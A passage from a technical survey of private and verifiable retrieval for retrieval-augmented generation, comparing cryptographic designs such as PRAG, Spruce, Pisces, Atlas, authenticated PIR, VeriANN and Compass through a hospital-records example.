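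The same design guards against dishonest users. The servers limit the number of guesses and results, and they check that users fetch only passages above the final threshold. A user therefore learns the returned passages and a few counts. This protection matters to a hospital that lets outside clinicians search its records. PRAG, by contrast, assumes that users follow the protocol too.

*CoSecRAG* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) hides the query and database vectors from two servers with a masking method that avoids slow multiplications during the search. It reports answering queries 19 to 58 times as fast as PRAG and up to 99 times as fast as p²RAG. These figures are hard to reconcile with those of Ming and colleagues. If p²RAG were always at least three times as fast as PRAG, a system 99 times as fast as p²RAG would be about 300 times as fast as PRAG. The teams probably compared different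 versions or settings, so multiplying the published speedups together could mislead a buyer.

Spruce replaces each vector with a 128-bit code, trained so that similar passages get similar codes. For example, the codes 1011 and 1001 differ in one position. The servers can find the differing positions without exchanging messages. They need to communicate only to count those positions and compare the count with a fixed limit. The client then downloads the full vectors of the passages within the limit, ranks the passages itself, and fetches the best ones with PIR.

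On collections of 383,000 to 5.4 million documents, a search took 0.21 to 2.97 seconds and kept at least 95% of the ranking quality of a full search. On the same machine, p²RAG took 1.4 to 21.7 seconds. These times assume a link of 10 gigabits per second between the servers. Searching the largest collection requires 486 MB of traffic per question, which takes about 40 seconds in total at 100 megabits per second. Servers run by separate organisations may well have the slower connection.

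Spruce also reveals more than PRAG's fully private versions. Both servers see the shortlist, typically 382 to 1,952 entries, but not which entries the client picks. The owner shuffles the documents beforehand, so a server sees only position numbers. Over many searches, however, a server can see which positions often appear together, and these probably hold similar documents. When Hua and Xiao tested this with 20,000 queries, between 10% and 28% of the guessed neighbours were right. The client also holds the key to the stored text, so the design suits hospital staff searching their own records in a rented cloud better than it suits an outside clinician.

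A delay of a second or two matters little next to the time a language model takes to write an answer. In *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (2026), the protected step of another private search system took 0.12 to 0.57 seconds, compared with 9 milliseconds for an ordinary search. A complete 128-token answer from a 32-billion-parameter model took 5.75 seconds without protection.

### Clustering with one server

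If the hospital runs its own search server, it needs to hide the clinician's question and the matches from that server, but not the records. *PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) does this by grouping the documents into clusters and publishing the centre of each one. The clinician's computer finds the centre closest to the query, uses encrypted PIR to download that whole cluster without revealing to the server which one it chose, and ranks the documents locally.

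In a test with 5,000 documents, this design took 16.84 seconds and scored 0.799 on NDCG@10, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system ranks relevant documents in its first ten results. Another design, which searches a graph of similar documents, scored 0.901 in 12.99 seconds. However, the graph search only finds the documents, so it would need more PIR requests to download their text.

The download is a serious drawback. In a separate scaling test, it grew from 47.6 MB to 474 MB per query. A collection of 5,000 passages of 300 words is only about 9 MB of plain text, so the clinician could download all of it and hide the query completely. PIR-RAG also gives the clinician every record in the cluster, including those of patients unrelated to the question. A hospital could hardly accept that, though a publisher of medical guidelines might.

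*RAGtime-PIANO* (Januszewicz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) hides the same things from the database server but fetches less text. The server uses homomorphic encryption to compare the encrypted query with the cluster centres. The client then uses PIR to fetch the vectors in the best clusters, and finally the best documents.

*PILLAR* (2026) describes a system for searching a publicly known collection. The system uses a private keyword search to choose candidate documents, then fetches only their vectors to rank them by meaning. The server learns neither the search terms nor which documents the client used. This would suit searches of published medical research, where only the clinician needs privacy.

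### Keywords and meaning together

Vector search is good at matching paraphrases, but a clinician may need to search for the exact name of a drug or gene. In *Pisces*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) combine both kinds of search. The server holds the documents and the user holds the query, and the system is designed to hide each side's data from the other.

To search by meaning, the two sides reduce their vectors to short binary codes, use these to choose candidates, and compute accurate similarities for the candidates with MPC. To search by keyword, they use private set intersection, which finds the entries two lists share without revealing the others. This gives the number of times each query word appears in each passage. The standard BM25 formula turns these counts into scores, giving more weight to rare words. Liang and colleagues count all the words in a single run, which cut this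 step from 1,052 to 2.35 seconds on one set of documents from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset.

On those documents, the search by meaning took about 20 seconds and moved 1.8 GB of data to return ten passages. Without the candidate step, it would have taken 34 seconds and moved 5.6 GB. But the faster search found only 80% of the passages that an unprotected search returned, compared with almost 100% for the slower one. Across all the datasets, the keyword search matched its unprotected version more closely, with 86% to 98% agreement. Some of the substituted passages must have been just as useful, because Pisces stayed within 1.87% of ordinary search when Liang and colleagues scored it against the datasets' correct passages.

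Liang and colleagues say that neither side should learn which documents the system retrieved, but their protocol reveals the candidate set to the server and the positions of the final matches to the user. When Hua and Xiao ran a patched version on 383,000 documents, the candidate set contained between 15% and 30% of the collection, which reveals little to the server about a single question. The user also learns how often each search word appears in every passage, which is a greater worry for a hospital. A search for a person's name could show whether the records mention that person, even if no passage comes back.

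### Protecting the records from the people who ask

Encryption between the clinician and the server does not stop the assistant from repeating confidential text in its answer. *Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) presents a method meant to stop users from extracting the document collection through the assistant's answers. The operator can still see the query and the matches.

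The operator multiplies every stored vector and every query vector by the same secret random matrix, which shortens each to 100 numbers. Distances between vectors stay roughly the same, so the search still finds relevant passages, but a close neighbour sometimes replaces the best match. Yao and colleagues argue that this substitution makes it harder to extract a particular record. But the neighbour could be just as confidential, so the case for the method depends on the measurements.

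In a test on company emails, an unprotected assistant leaked 217 addresses, phone numbers and links, while the protected one leaked 3. On court records, the protection cut leakage from 21% to 2% with one language model, and answer quality fell only from 97.3 to 95.4 on a 100-point scale. With a smaller model, leakage fell from 38% to 2%, but quality dropped from 97.2 to 66.7.

Yao and colleagues offer no formal privacy guarantee. They compare their method with ones based on differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any single record has a provably limited effect on what others can observe. Their method leaked about as little as the stricter of these and usually gave better answers. The attackers in their tests saw only the assistant's text, not the vectors. A new attack could extract more, so an auditor should treat the results as evidence only about the attacks tested.

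### Apple's photo search

Apple's Enhanced Visual Search is a private search by meaning that lets people find photos by the landmarks in them, even if the photos have no location data. A model on the phone looks for a possible landmark and turns that part of the picture into a vector. The phone compares the vector with a stored list of cluster centres to choose a section of Apple's landmark index, called a shard. It then encrypts the vector and sends it to Apple with the shard's number. Apple's server computes encrypted similarity scores for that shard alone, and the phone decrypts them and chooses the best match.

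The server can see the shard number, which hints at what is in the photo. The phone masks this by sending fake requests along with the real ones, and a relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address. Apple reports differential privacy parameters of ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Roughly, this means a user's real requests can change the probability of anything the server observes by a factor of at most 2.2 (e to the power 0.8), apart from an allowance of one in a million.

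This design comes closer than the others to hiding the search itself, because Apple cannot easily tell whether a request is real or who sent it. The relay sees the phone's address, so the sender stays hidden only if Apple and the relay operator do not combine their records. Apple's *About Enhanced Visual Search in Photos* says that Apple does not store requests after returning the results, but the encryption does not enforce that promise.

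The method also works better when many people use it, because each query is hidden among other users' queries. Apple's *Scalable Private Search with Wally*, which describes the underlying system, reports eight million queries in 117 minutes, or about 1,140 per second. A specialist hospital might receive a few dozen an hour, so each clinician would need many more fake queries for the same protection.

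### When a server breaks the rules

The table shows from whom each design hides the query, the documents and the matches, and the assumptions this protection depends on.

| Design | Query | Documents | Matches | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAG, Zyskind and colleagues | The servers | The servers | The servers, except in the leaky version | Fewer than half the servers are corrupt, and all parties follow the protocol |
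| p²RAG, Ming and colleagues | The servers | The servers, and users beyond the returned passages and some counts | The servers | Two servers follow the protocol and do not collude |
| Spruce, Hua and Xiao | The servers | The servers | The servers see a shortlist but not the final choice | Two servers follow the protocol and do not collude |
| PIR-RAG, Wang and colleagues | The server | Nobody | The server | The server follows the protocol |
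| Pisces, Liang and colleagues | The server | Users, apart from word counts | The server sees a broad set of candidates | Both sides follow the protocol |
| Random projection, Yao and colleagues | Nobody | Users, according to tests | Nobody | Attackers see only the answers |
| Photo search, Apple | Apple | Not a secret | Apple sees the shard, masked by fake requests | Apple and the relay do not combine records |

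Most of these designs assume that servers are "semi-honest", meaning they follow the protocol but may analyze everything they process. The assumption covers a curious employee who reads the logs, but not an operator who changes the software or an intruder who takes control of the machine. A server compromised in either way could return an outdated record, and in some designs the client's reaction to a bad result would also reveal something about the query.

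Zyskind and colleagues considered the assumption reasonable if each server ran inside a TEE or its operator had strong reasons to keep the data intact. They also noted that known techniques could extend PRAG to servers that deviate from the protocol, but they did not measure the added overhead. Ming and colleagues dropped the assumption for users but kept it for servers.

A few designs also drop the assumption that servers follow the protocol. *Quantization Enables Private Dense Retrieval against Malicious Service Providers* (Tremblay Thibault, 2026) and *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combine a private query with checks on what the server returns. Hua and Xiao also point to Compass, an encrypted search system for people storing their own documents on an untrusted server. Compass hides the route through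 the index even from a server that breaks the protocol, but it needs eight or nine exchanges per search and 3.2 to 6.8 times the server memory of an unprotected index.

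## Proving that a search was carried out correctly

A clinician cannot tell from a list of retrieved passages whether the server stopped the search early to save computing time, used last month's records or favoured some results over others. The hospital can produce a zero-knowledge proof that lets the clinician detect any of these problems without seeing the rest of the hospital's records.

### The claim

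The public parts of the claim are a commitment c to an index snapshot, a query vector q, a list of results R, and a named search algorithm with its settings. The index G stays secret. In the version that Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues (2026) give in *Atlas*, the hospital proves that it knows some G for which two conditions hold:

- c is the commitment to G.
- Running the named algorithm on G with the query q gives R.

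Readers can easily overestimate what such a proof shows. Suppose the hospital has six passages, each with a one-number vector: 1, 2, 9, 16, 17 and 18. The index puts the first three in a cluster centred at 4 and the others in a cluster centred at 17. The named algorithm opens the cluster whose centre is nearest the query and returns the closest passage inside it.

For a query at 11, the second centre is nearer than the first (6 away rather than 7), so the algorithm searches only the second cluster and returns the passage at 16, which is 5 away. The passage at 9 is only 2 away, but it is in the other cluster, which was not searched. The proof is still valid. A server that returned the passage at 9 could not produce a valid proof, because the named algorithm does not give that result.

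The proof therefore leaves three stronger claims open:

- The results are the closest passages. This would follow only if the named algorithm compared the query with every passage.
- The hospital built the index properly. If its software had filed the passage at 16 in the first cluster by mistake, the search would have returned 17, again with a valid proof.
- The passages are true. A record with the wrong dose, or one that somebody planted, passes as easily as a correct one.

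Researchers have mostly given up the first of these deliberately. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* that proving exact results takes too much computation for long vectors and defeats the purpose of approximate search. They argue that a proof should instead show that the server ran the algorithm faithfully. For a small collection, the hospital could still name exhaustive search as its algorithm and prove that it ran that search faithfully.

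### Why clusters are easier to prove than graphs

A proof system needs a circuit whose size and shape are fixed before the query arrives. An ordinary program runs only the branch it chooses, but a circuit has to compute both results, x₀ and x₁, and then select one with a secret bit b, using y = (1 − b)x₀ + bx₁. If a loop can run 10 or 100 times, the circuit has to include 100 iterations.

Cluster search fits this restriction well because it opens a preset number of clusters. If all clusters are the same size, every query takes the same amount of work.

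Many large services use graph search instead, usually an algorithm called HNSW. Its index links each vector to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the query. Suppose the six passages form a chain from 18 down to 1, and the search starts at 18. For the query at 11, it moves to 17, then 16, then 9, which is the passage that cluster search missed. It stops there because the next passage, at 2, is farther from the query. For a query at 17.2, it stops after one move, but the circuit still has to allow for the longest search.

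The real algorithm, HNSW, is harder to prove than this chain. Its graph has several layers, and the upper ones contain few vectors so that the search can make long jumps. The search keeps a list of promising candidates in the bottom layer, so each move there depends on everything it has seen so far. Some graph problems have short certificates that let a checker verify the answer without repeating the full computation, but Avramov and colleagues note that HNSW has none, so a proof has to cover the whole search.

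Graph search takes more effort than cluster search but gives better results. Cluster search chooses its clusters once, at the start, and cannot reach a closer passage outside them, whereas graph search can use each new distance it measures to decide where to look next.

### Proofs for cluster search

Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, prove a cluster search in which every query goes through the same five steps.

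1. Compute the distance from the query to every cluster centre.
2. Pick the nearest few clusters.
3. Build distance tables. The index stores each vector in compressed form, as eight codes that each stand for a typical block of numbers. The tables give the distance between each block of the query and each typical block.
4. Score every passage in the chosen clusters by adding up eight table entries.
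5. Return the passages with the lowest scores.

The hospital's software makes the clusters equal in size by moving vectors from overfull clusters to nearby ones and filling the empty places with dummy entries. In a test collection of a million vectors, it had to move fewer than 10,000.

Steps 2 and 5 require sorting, which takes up a lot of space in a circuit. V3DB sorts outside the circuit and proves that the sorted list has the same entries as the original. Suppose the scores are 5, 2 and 7, and the sorted list is 2, 5, 7. Subtracting each score from a random number, say 10, and multiplying the results gives (10 − 5)(10 − 2)(10 − 7) = 120 for both lists. If the server had replaced the 5 with a 6, the product for its list would have been 96. The circuit then only has to check that the returned scores are in order and that none of the other scores is lower. With this and a similar method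 for the table lookups, Qiu and colleagues cut the proving time by a factor of up to 22.

The server answers immediately and computes a proof only if someone challenges the answer, as in the "predict, then prove" strategy for models. The hospital must therefore keep each snapshot for as long as it accepts challenges to searches of that snapshot. V3DB doesn't prevent the hospital from refusing to produce a proof, but a refusal would be visible.

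For a million vectors of 128 numbers each, generating a proof took 6.4 seconds on a server with 256 processor cores. In separate tests, checking a proof took between 6 and 13 milliseconds. The proof hides the index and the steps of the search, but anyone who checks it sees the query vector.

The weak point is search quality. At this setting, the first result was the true closest vector for only 29% of queries, and it was among the first ten results for 67%. A slower setting, whose proofs took 29 seconds, raised these figures to 33% and 75%. An ordinary search with the same kind of index did no better, so the errors come from the clusters and the compression, not from the preparation for proving.

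*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also proves an approximate search over a secret dataset without proving a full sort. The system took 96 seconds to produce a proof for a 37 GB dataset and 3 seconds to check it. Avramov and colleagues say that VeriRAG uses a compressed cluster index like V3DB's, and that its proving time grows with the collection, from 6.6 seconds for SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, to 96 seconds for the much larger KILT.

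*VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the compression. Its proof covers the choice of clusters, the exact scoring of every full vector in them, the selection of the best results and the link between those results and the text the service returns. Generating a proof took 5.9 seconds for an index of 32 million vectors and 11.57 seconds for one of 8 million longer vectors, with 768 numbers each. Checking one took 0.62 to 1.48 seconds, much longer than for V3DB. Exact scoring removes the errors that compression causes, but a search can still miss a passage just across a cluster boundary, like the one at 9.

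### Proofs for graph search

*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented the first proof system designed for HNSW. The system guarantees what the paper calls "service consistency", meaning that the results match those of an agreed search of a committed database with a committed index. A typical proof for a million vectors took 50 seconds on a single processor thread.

The system searches the graph one layer at a time, and its proof reveals how many steps the search took in each layer. The clinician already knows the query, so the leaked information is about the hospital's index. One count reveals very little, but a user who sent thousands of queries might learn something about how the index is arranged.

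Atlas avoids this leak by joining the upper layers into a single graph, where moving down a layer means following a link like any other, and by setting a fixed limit on the total number of search steps. Every proof therefore has the same shape, whatever the query.

Atlas also simplifies how the search updates its list of candidates. Standard HNSW adds neighbours one at a time and drops the farthest candidate whenever the list is full. Suppose the list holds two candidates at distances 4 and 9, and the search finds neighbours at 3, 6 and 8. If it adds 6 first, the list becomes 4 and 6, then 3 and 4. If it adds 3 first, the list immediately becomes 3 and 4. The order doesn't affect the final list, so Atlas merges all the neighbours in one step and keeps the closest. Avramov and colleagues prove that the altered search returns the same result as HNSW if the step limit is high enough.

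Most of the work that depends on the size of the collection happens once, when the hospital builds the index. After that, the work required for each proof depends on how many steps the search takes through the index. A hospital that adds records every day would have to repeat or update this preparation for each new snapshot.

For a million vectors of 128 numbers, Atlas took 0.8 seconds to prove a query, and checking the proof took 40 milliseconds. For 100 million vectors, proving took 2.0 seconds and checking took 70 milliseconds. The proof was 16.5 kB in both cases. These times are for a server with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory, with settings that returned the true closest vector for more than 90% of queries.

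The step limit makes the search slightly less accurate. In the accuracy tests, Avramov and colleagues measured how many steps the queries needed and set the limit so that 95% of them could finish. The others stopped early and returned the best passages found so far. On the collections whose vectors were already whole numbers, the share of queries that returned the true closest vector stayed within 0.8 percentage points of ordinary HNSW. The limit also made the record of the search that the proof has to cover 13% to 57% shorter than it would be with a limit high enough for every query.

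Rounding can reduce accuracy more. Atlas stores each number in 8 bits, and on a collection of vectors with 960 decimal numbers each, this rounding alone reduced the share of correct first results from 92.6% to 87.4%.

A search that stops at the limit still has a valid proof, because the limit is part of the named algorithm. With a limit of two moves, the search for 11 in the chain of passages would end at 16. A hospital could publish a very low limit, return poor results and still prove that it ran every search correctly. The clinician or the regulator therefore has to judge the published settings as well as check the proofs.

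The table compares the published proving times.

| System | Type of search | Collection | Time to prove one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3DB, Qiu and colleagues | Clusters, compressed vectors | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 6.4 seconds |
| V3DB, Qiu and colleagues | Clusters, compressed vectors | 8.8 million vectors of 384 numbers | 60 seconds (estimate) |
| VeriRAG, Lin and colleagues | Clusters, compressed vectors | 37 GB of data | 96 seconds |
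| VERIF, Zhang and colleagues | Clusters, full vectors | 32 million SIFT vectors (128 numbers) | 5.9 seconds |
| VERIF, Zhang and colleagues | Clusters, full vectors | 8 million vectors of 768 numbers | 11.57 seconds |
| zkRAG, Jiang and colleagues | Graph | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 50 seconds (one thread) |
| Atlas, Avramov and colleagues | Graph | 1 million vectors of 128 numbers | 0.8 seconds |
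| Atlas, Avramov and colleagues | Graph | 100 million vectors of 128 numbers | 2.0 seconds |
| Atlas, Avramov and colleagues | Graph | 1 million vectors of 960 numbers | 36.66 seconds |

The hardware and accuracy differ from row to row, so the times are not directly comparable. Avramov and colleagues ran closer comparisons. With the same search settings and one thread each, on processors of similar speed, Atlas took 18.6 seconds and zkRAG took 51.5. Atlas also matched every level of accuracy V3DB could reach, and was 10 to 45 times as fast. The comparisons did not include VERIF, which may be the stronger competitor for long vectors.

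Vector length matters because the fastest Atlas results are for short vectors that represent images, while vectors that represent text are usually several times as long. In a complete RAG system, Atlas needed 13.3 seconds per query at its most accurate setting, and its answers scored 73.6 out of 100 on SQuAD for overlap with the correct answer. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers cut the proving time to 4.3 seconds and lowered scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points across four sets of questions.

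At a faster setting, Atlas scored 60.3 on SQuAD with proofs that took 2.5 seconds, compared with 46.9 and 6.6 seconds for VeriRAG. Both used the same language model, so most of the gap in scores probably comes from the passages each search found. A proof that takes several seconds could reach the clinician at about the same time as the assistant's answer.

### Letting the client repeat the search

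If the index is not secret, the client can check a search without a zero-knowledge proof. The server sends every vector that the search visited, along with hashes that tie them to the signed commitment, and the client reruns the search on this small part of the graph. When Zhou and colleagues tried this on about a million text vectors of 3,072 numbers each, the evidence for one query was 77.61 MB, and the vectors made up 93% of it.

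VIDA sends a short commitment in place of each vector, along with a single proof that all the distances are correct. Over a 40-megabit connection, a query took 0.63 seconds, including the search and the check, compared with 3.6 to 16.7 seconds for versions that send the vectors. VIDA is far more efficient than Atlas for long vectors, but the client learns which passages the search visited, how the index links them and how far each one is from the query. That might be acceptable to a publisher of medical guidelines, but probably not to a hospital with confidential records.

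### Who sees the query and who vouches for the index

The threat model for Atlas allows the provider to cheat in any way, but it assumes that the client sends the query to the provider in the clear, which matters for a combined system. The zero-knowledge property hides the hospital's index from the clinician but does not hide the clinician's query from the hospital. A regulator who checks the proof also needs the query, because it is part of the public claim. V3DB has the same limitation.

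Most private search designs, by contrast, hide the query but rely on the server to search honestly. Combining privacy with proof of a correct search is difficult because the hospital builds its proof from a full record of the search, which would reveal much of the query. Hui and colleagues do both by using two servers that do not collude.

The other condition is that the index must be well formed, which the proof does not cover. If a software fault had left out the link between 16 and 9 in the chain of passages, no search starting at 18 could reach the passages at 9, 2 and 1, yet every proof would be valid. Avramov and colleagues point out that existing techniques can prove that the links join close vectors, but this would be a separate proof requiring its own computation.

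Atlas also assumes that clients can learn the provider's commitment before they send queries. If the hospital could give each clinician a different commitment, it could keep a different index for each one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the data owner or a trusted index builder should sign a list of approved snapshots. They add that this list could be supported by a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change unnoticed, so that all users can confirm they have the same commitment. They state that their proof does not reject a poor, outdated or manipulated snapshot if the operator committed to it and then searched it correctly.

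How much the signature helps depends on who runs the search. If the hospital rents a server from a cloud company, the hospital's signature stops the company from substituting another index. If the hospital runs its own server, the signature shows only that the hospital vouches for that snapshot. A regulator who doubts the hospital would have to compare the index with the underlying records, or have an independent party build the index.

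## Retrieval that is private and checkable at once

A clinician who searches a hospital's records wants to hide the query from the server and also to know that the server searched properly. Private retrieval and verifiable computation cannot simply be combined to do this, because the server builds the usual proof from a full record of the search, and private retrieval hides the query from the server.

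The distances in that record would be enough to reveal the query. In the earlier example, with passages at 1, 2, 9, 16, 17 and 18, if the passage at 9 is 2 away from the query and the one at 16 is 5 away, the query must be 11.

A server can prove that it performed agreed operations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. This is practical for basic PIR, because the server processes every record the same way, whichever one the client requests. It is much harder for graph search, because a server that can't read the distances can't choose which node to visit next.

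### How a complaint can reveal the query

One workaround is to authenticate the records. The hospital hashes its records into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, the single hash at the top. With each record, it stores the neighbouring hashes needed to recalculate the root, about 20 per record in a database of a million. The clinician's computer fetches a record and its hashes with ordinary PIR, recalculates the root and compares it with the published one.

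The client's check catches a false record, but it can also expose the query. *Authenticated private information retrieval* (Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues, 2023) describes this danger, which cryptographers call selective failure. If a server alters only some records, the check fails only when the client asked for one of them. A server that finds out whether the check failed therefore learns something about the query, even though the encryption worked. For example, if the server altered only the record on one rare disease, a client who reported a failed check would reveal that they had looked up that disease.

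Clients can't easily hide a failure. Dietz and Tessaro point out in *Fully Malicious Authenticated PIR* that an application tends to behave differently after a failure, in ways others can observe. The clinician's assistant might repeat the request, or the clinician might phone the hospital. Auditing adds to the problem, because a regulator would want clinicians to report failed checks and the hospital to investigate them.

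De Castro and Lee (2024) note in *VeriSimplePIR* that servers also depart from a protocol by accident, because of software bugs and faulty hardware, and a server with a damaged disk could end up with the same information as a dishonest one.

When records are signed individually, the server could also return last year's record or another patient's and still pass the check, unless each signature covers the record's position and the database version.

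### Authenticated PIR

In authenticated private information retrieval (PIR), the client either receives the authentic record or rejects the reply, and the server learns nothing about the query even if it finds out whether the client rejected the reply. Colombo and colleagues designed multi-server and single-server versions.

In the multi-server version, each server holds a full copy of the database, and at least one server must be honest. Each server sends the client the root of its Merkle tree, and the client stops if the roots differ. If they match, the client uses a suitable PIR scheme to fetch the record and the hashes that link it to the root.

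The earlier two-server example shows why a complaint is harmless here. The servers replied 17 and 47, and the client took the difference, 30. If the second server had replied 48, the result would have been off by 1 and failed the check whichever record the client wanted. The server would already have known that its answer was false, so it would have learned nothing from the complaint. This holds only if the check rejects every altered result. Some digital signatures remain valid after certain changes, and using them could bring the leak back.

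Ke, Qin and Zhang (2026) proved a general version of this idea in *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR*. If a scheme hides the query from any t colluding servers, and no t servers can get a false record accepted except with negligible probability, then the scheme also resists selective failure, without modification or extra computation. The theorem covers schemes whose security does not depend on any hard mathematical problem, so a future mathematical advance would not expose old queries, though more than t colluding servers still could.

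The multi-server version adds little delay. Colombo and colleagues built a directory of 3.5 million public encryption keys on two servers, and looking up a key took 1.11 seconds, compared with 1.10 without authentication. Across their tests of this scheme, authentication multiplied computation by less than 2.7 and traffic by less than 1.8. But every server needs a readable copy of the whole database, so the scheme suits a public directory better than a hospital's confidential records.

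With a single server, the client can't compare the reply with one from an honest server, so it needs a digest (a commitment to the database) from a source it trusts. If the hospital rents a cloud server, the hospital can publish the digest. The client builds secret random values into its query, then uses them with the digest to check the reply. The clinician could not show a regulator this check without handing over the secret values, which would reveal the query.

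The fastest of the single-server schemes also required 30 to 100 times as much computation as the fastest ordinary PIR, and the basic ones fetch only one bit at a time.

### When the server chooses the digest

A hospital that runs its own search server also produces the digest. Colombo and colleagues assumed that the digest was generated honestly, but a malformed one can reintroduce selective failure.

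Dietz and Tessaro removed this assumption from one of the single-server schemes. Before making real queries, the client sends test queries that the server can't distinguish from real ones. If the server answers κ of them correctly, the client can be confident with probability 1 − 1/2^κ that complaints will not expose later queries. With ten tests, this probability is about 99.9%. A client can safely complain about a failed test because the test contains no medical question. With 80 tests and a 4 GiB database, the test phase uses about 260 MiB of traffic once per client, and the client keeps a 6 MiB digest.

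VeriSimplePIR has a longer setup but faster queries. The server first proves that it holds some fixed database that matches the digest. The client and server also prepare a proof that the client can reuse to check any number of replies. Each query then needs 1.1 to 1.5 times the traffic of SimplePIR, the unverified scheme that de Castro and Lee built on. The setup for a 4 GiB database requires almost 2 GiB of traffic, and the client must store more than 600 MiB of it. If the client rejects a reply, it must repeat the setup because the check depends on secret values that a cheating server may have started to uncover.

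That rule matters for a hospital with unreliable hardware because every corrupted reply would trigger another 2 GiB download. Dietz and Tessaro's scheme avoids the repeated downloads but requires more computation on the server. Neither scheme can prove that the digest was computed from the right database.

### Why an authentic record can still be the wrong one

Authenticated private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client ask for record 4 and confirm that it received record 4. The clinician has a question but no record number, so something else has to choose which record to request.

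In the example, a client with a query at 11 could fetch the fourth passage, at 16, and find it authentic, although the passage at 9 is closer. If a server suggested the number 4, nobody has checked the ranking behind that suggestion. The multi-server schemes of Colombo and colleagues can also count or add up the records that meet a hidden condition, such as all keys of a certain type. Finding the closest few of a million vectors is different because it requires calculating many similarities and comparing them.

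The ranking can happen where the servers can't see it, on the client's own computer, or inside secure hardware. Researchers have built a system of each kind, and each suits different data owners.

### VeriANN

In May 2026, Hui and colleagues presented VeriANN, which they describe as the first encrypted approximate search to combine query privacy, database confidentiality and verifiable results against malicious servers. It uses two servers and assumes they do not collude.

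The system avoids calculating distances during the private ranking. It relies on locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into groups called buckets so that close vectors often share one. Because any single set of buckets can separate close neighbours, the index uses several sets with different boundaries. Suppose three sets cut the number line into intervals of 8, starting at 0, 3 and 6. The query at 11 shares a bucket with these passages:

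| Set of buckets | Bucket containing 11 | Passages in it |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0 | 8 to just under 16 | 9 |
| Starts at 3 | 11 to just under 19 | 16, 17, 18 |
| Starts at 6 | 6 to just under 14 | 9 |

The passage at 9 appears twice and the others once, so ranking by count puts the closest passage first. Real vectors need more complex buckets, and ranking by count can still put two passages in the wrong order.

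VeriANN combines this index with three cryptographic tools:

- Private fetching. In the earlier two-server example, the client sent each server a random set of positions. A distributed point function shrinks each set to a short key, which the server expands into the full set. Neither key alone reveals which bucket the client wants.
- Authenticated garbled circuits. A garbled circuit is a scrambled version of a calculation that one party prepares and another evaluates without seeing the values inside. The authenticated kind lets the honest party detect tampering by the other. VeriANN uses these circuits to decrypt the buckets, count how often each passage appears and select the top results.
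- A Merkle tree over the encrypted index. The circuit also recalculates the root from the data it used, and the client compares that one hash with the published root.

Running all these steps inside the authenticated computation is meant to prevent selective failure. If the servers decrypted and ranked the buckets in separate stages, each with its own check, a dishonest server might learn something from the stage at which the search stopped.

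The counting method also saves work. Comparing every pair among 1,000 candidates takes about half a million comparisons. Hui and colleagues instead sort the candidates so that repeated entries are next to each other, which takes tens of thousands of steps.

On collections of about a million vectors, Hui and colleagues report a total delay measured in seconds and client-to-server traffic measured in kilobytes. They also report that verification adds very little delay. Both results depend partly on a pool of partly built circuits that the servers prepare before the query arrives. A garbled circuit is safe to use only once, so a busy service would have to keep refilling the pool. The traffic figure also excludes communication between the servers, which was the main overhead in Spruce, an earlier two-server design.

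The client can confirm that the results came from the agreed approximate search of the committed index. This check has the same limits as the zero-knowledge proofs of search. VeriANN returns only the identifiers of the matching passages, so the clinician's computer still has to fetch their text. An ordinary download would show the hospital which passages matched, and an unauthenticated PIR scheme would bring back the risk of selective failure.

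The non-collusion assumption matters more here than in a design that offers only privacy, because all of VeriANN's guarantees depend on it, including the correctness of results. A zero-knowledge proof of a search, by contrast, stays sound even if everyone on the provider's side colludes. A regulator who trusts neither server therefore gets weaker evidence from VeriANN than from Atlas, although the clinician gets much better privacy.

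### When the client owns the records

A client that owns the records can run the graph search itself and use the server only for storage, as in *Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025). This approach needs no second server and no proof of the search.

Compass hides the route through the graph with oblivious RAM (ORAM), a method of reading encrypted storage without revealing which item the client reads. The server stores the data in a tree, and the client assigns each item to a random branch. To read an item on branch 2, the client downloads the whole branch, reassigns the item to a new random branch, say 4, and writes re-encrypted data back. The next request for that item goes to branch 4, so the server sees only a series of random branches.

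Hashes in the tree let the client detect altered data. The client checks the whole branch, so whether the check fails depends on which branch the server altered, which the server already knows, and not on which item the client wanted. Once the client has authentic data and ranks it on its own machine, it doesn't need proof that someone else ranked it correctly.

A plain version of this design would be very slow, since a graph search can visit hundreds of items and look at the neighbours of each. Zhu and colleagues store a small compressed summary on the client's computer, which helps the client fetch only the neighbours in the direction of the query. The client also requests several likely next steps at once. These and other changes made the search up to 125 times as fast. On collections the size of one user's data, a search took 0.05 to 0.09 seconds with the server in the same region and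 0.77 to 1.03 seconds across regions. On MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, it took 13 seconds over a slow connection.

A later system, BiSON, extends this kind of private search to a billion vectors. *BiSON* (Das, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 28 times less communication and up to 23.5 times lower latency than Compass. An owner who wants Compass's protection against altered results should confirm that BiSON also provides it before switching.

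Compass would suit the specialist hospital if its own staff searched records on a rented server. It does not suit the outside clinician, who as the client would hold the keys and could read everything in the collection. Zhu and colleagues did not design it for data sharing. The server can also detect when someone searches, and it could delete the records.

### Moving the client into secure hardware

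Onyx runs the work that Compass does on the client inside a TEE on the server. The user's computer only sends the query and receives the results, which removes the repeated exchanges across the network.

The TEE's protected memory is expensive. Rathee, Watson and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Onyx* that an index of 20 million vectors would take 64 GB of memory, or about 2 GB with most of the index on disk. The disk lies outside the TEE, so the machine's operator can see which blocks the program reads, even if the blocks are encrypted. The paper cites an attack on encrypted keyword search that recovered about 85% of queries using access patterns and about ten known queries. To hide the access pattern, Onyx reads the disk through ORAM.

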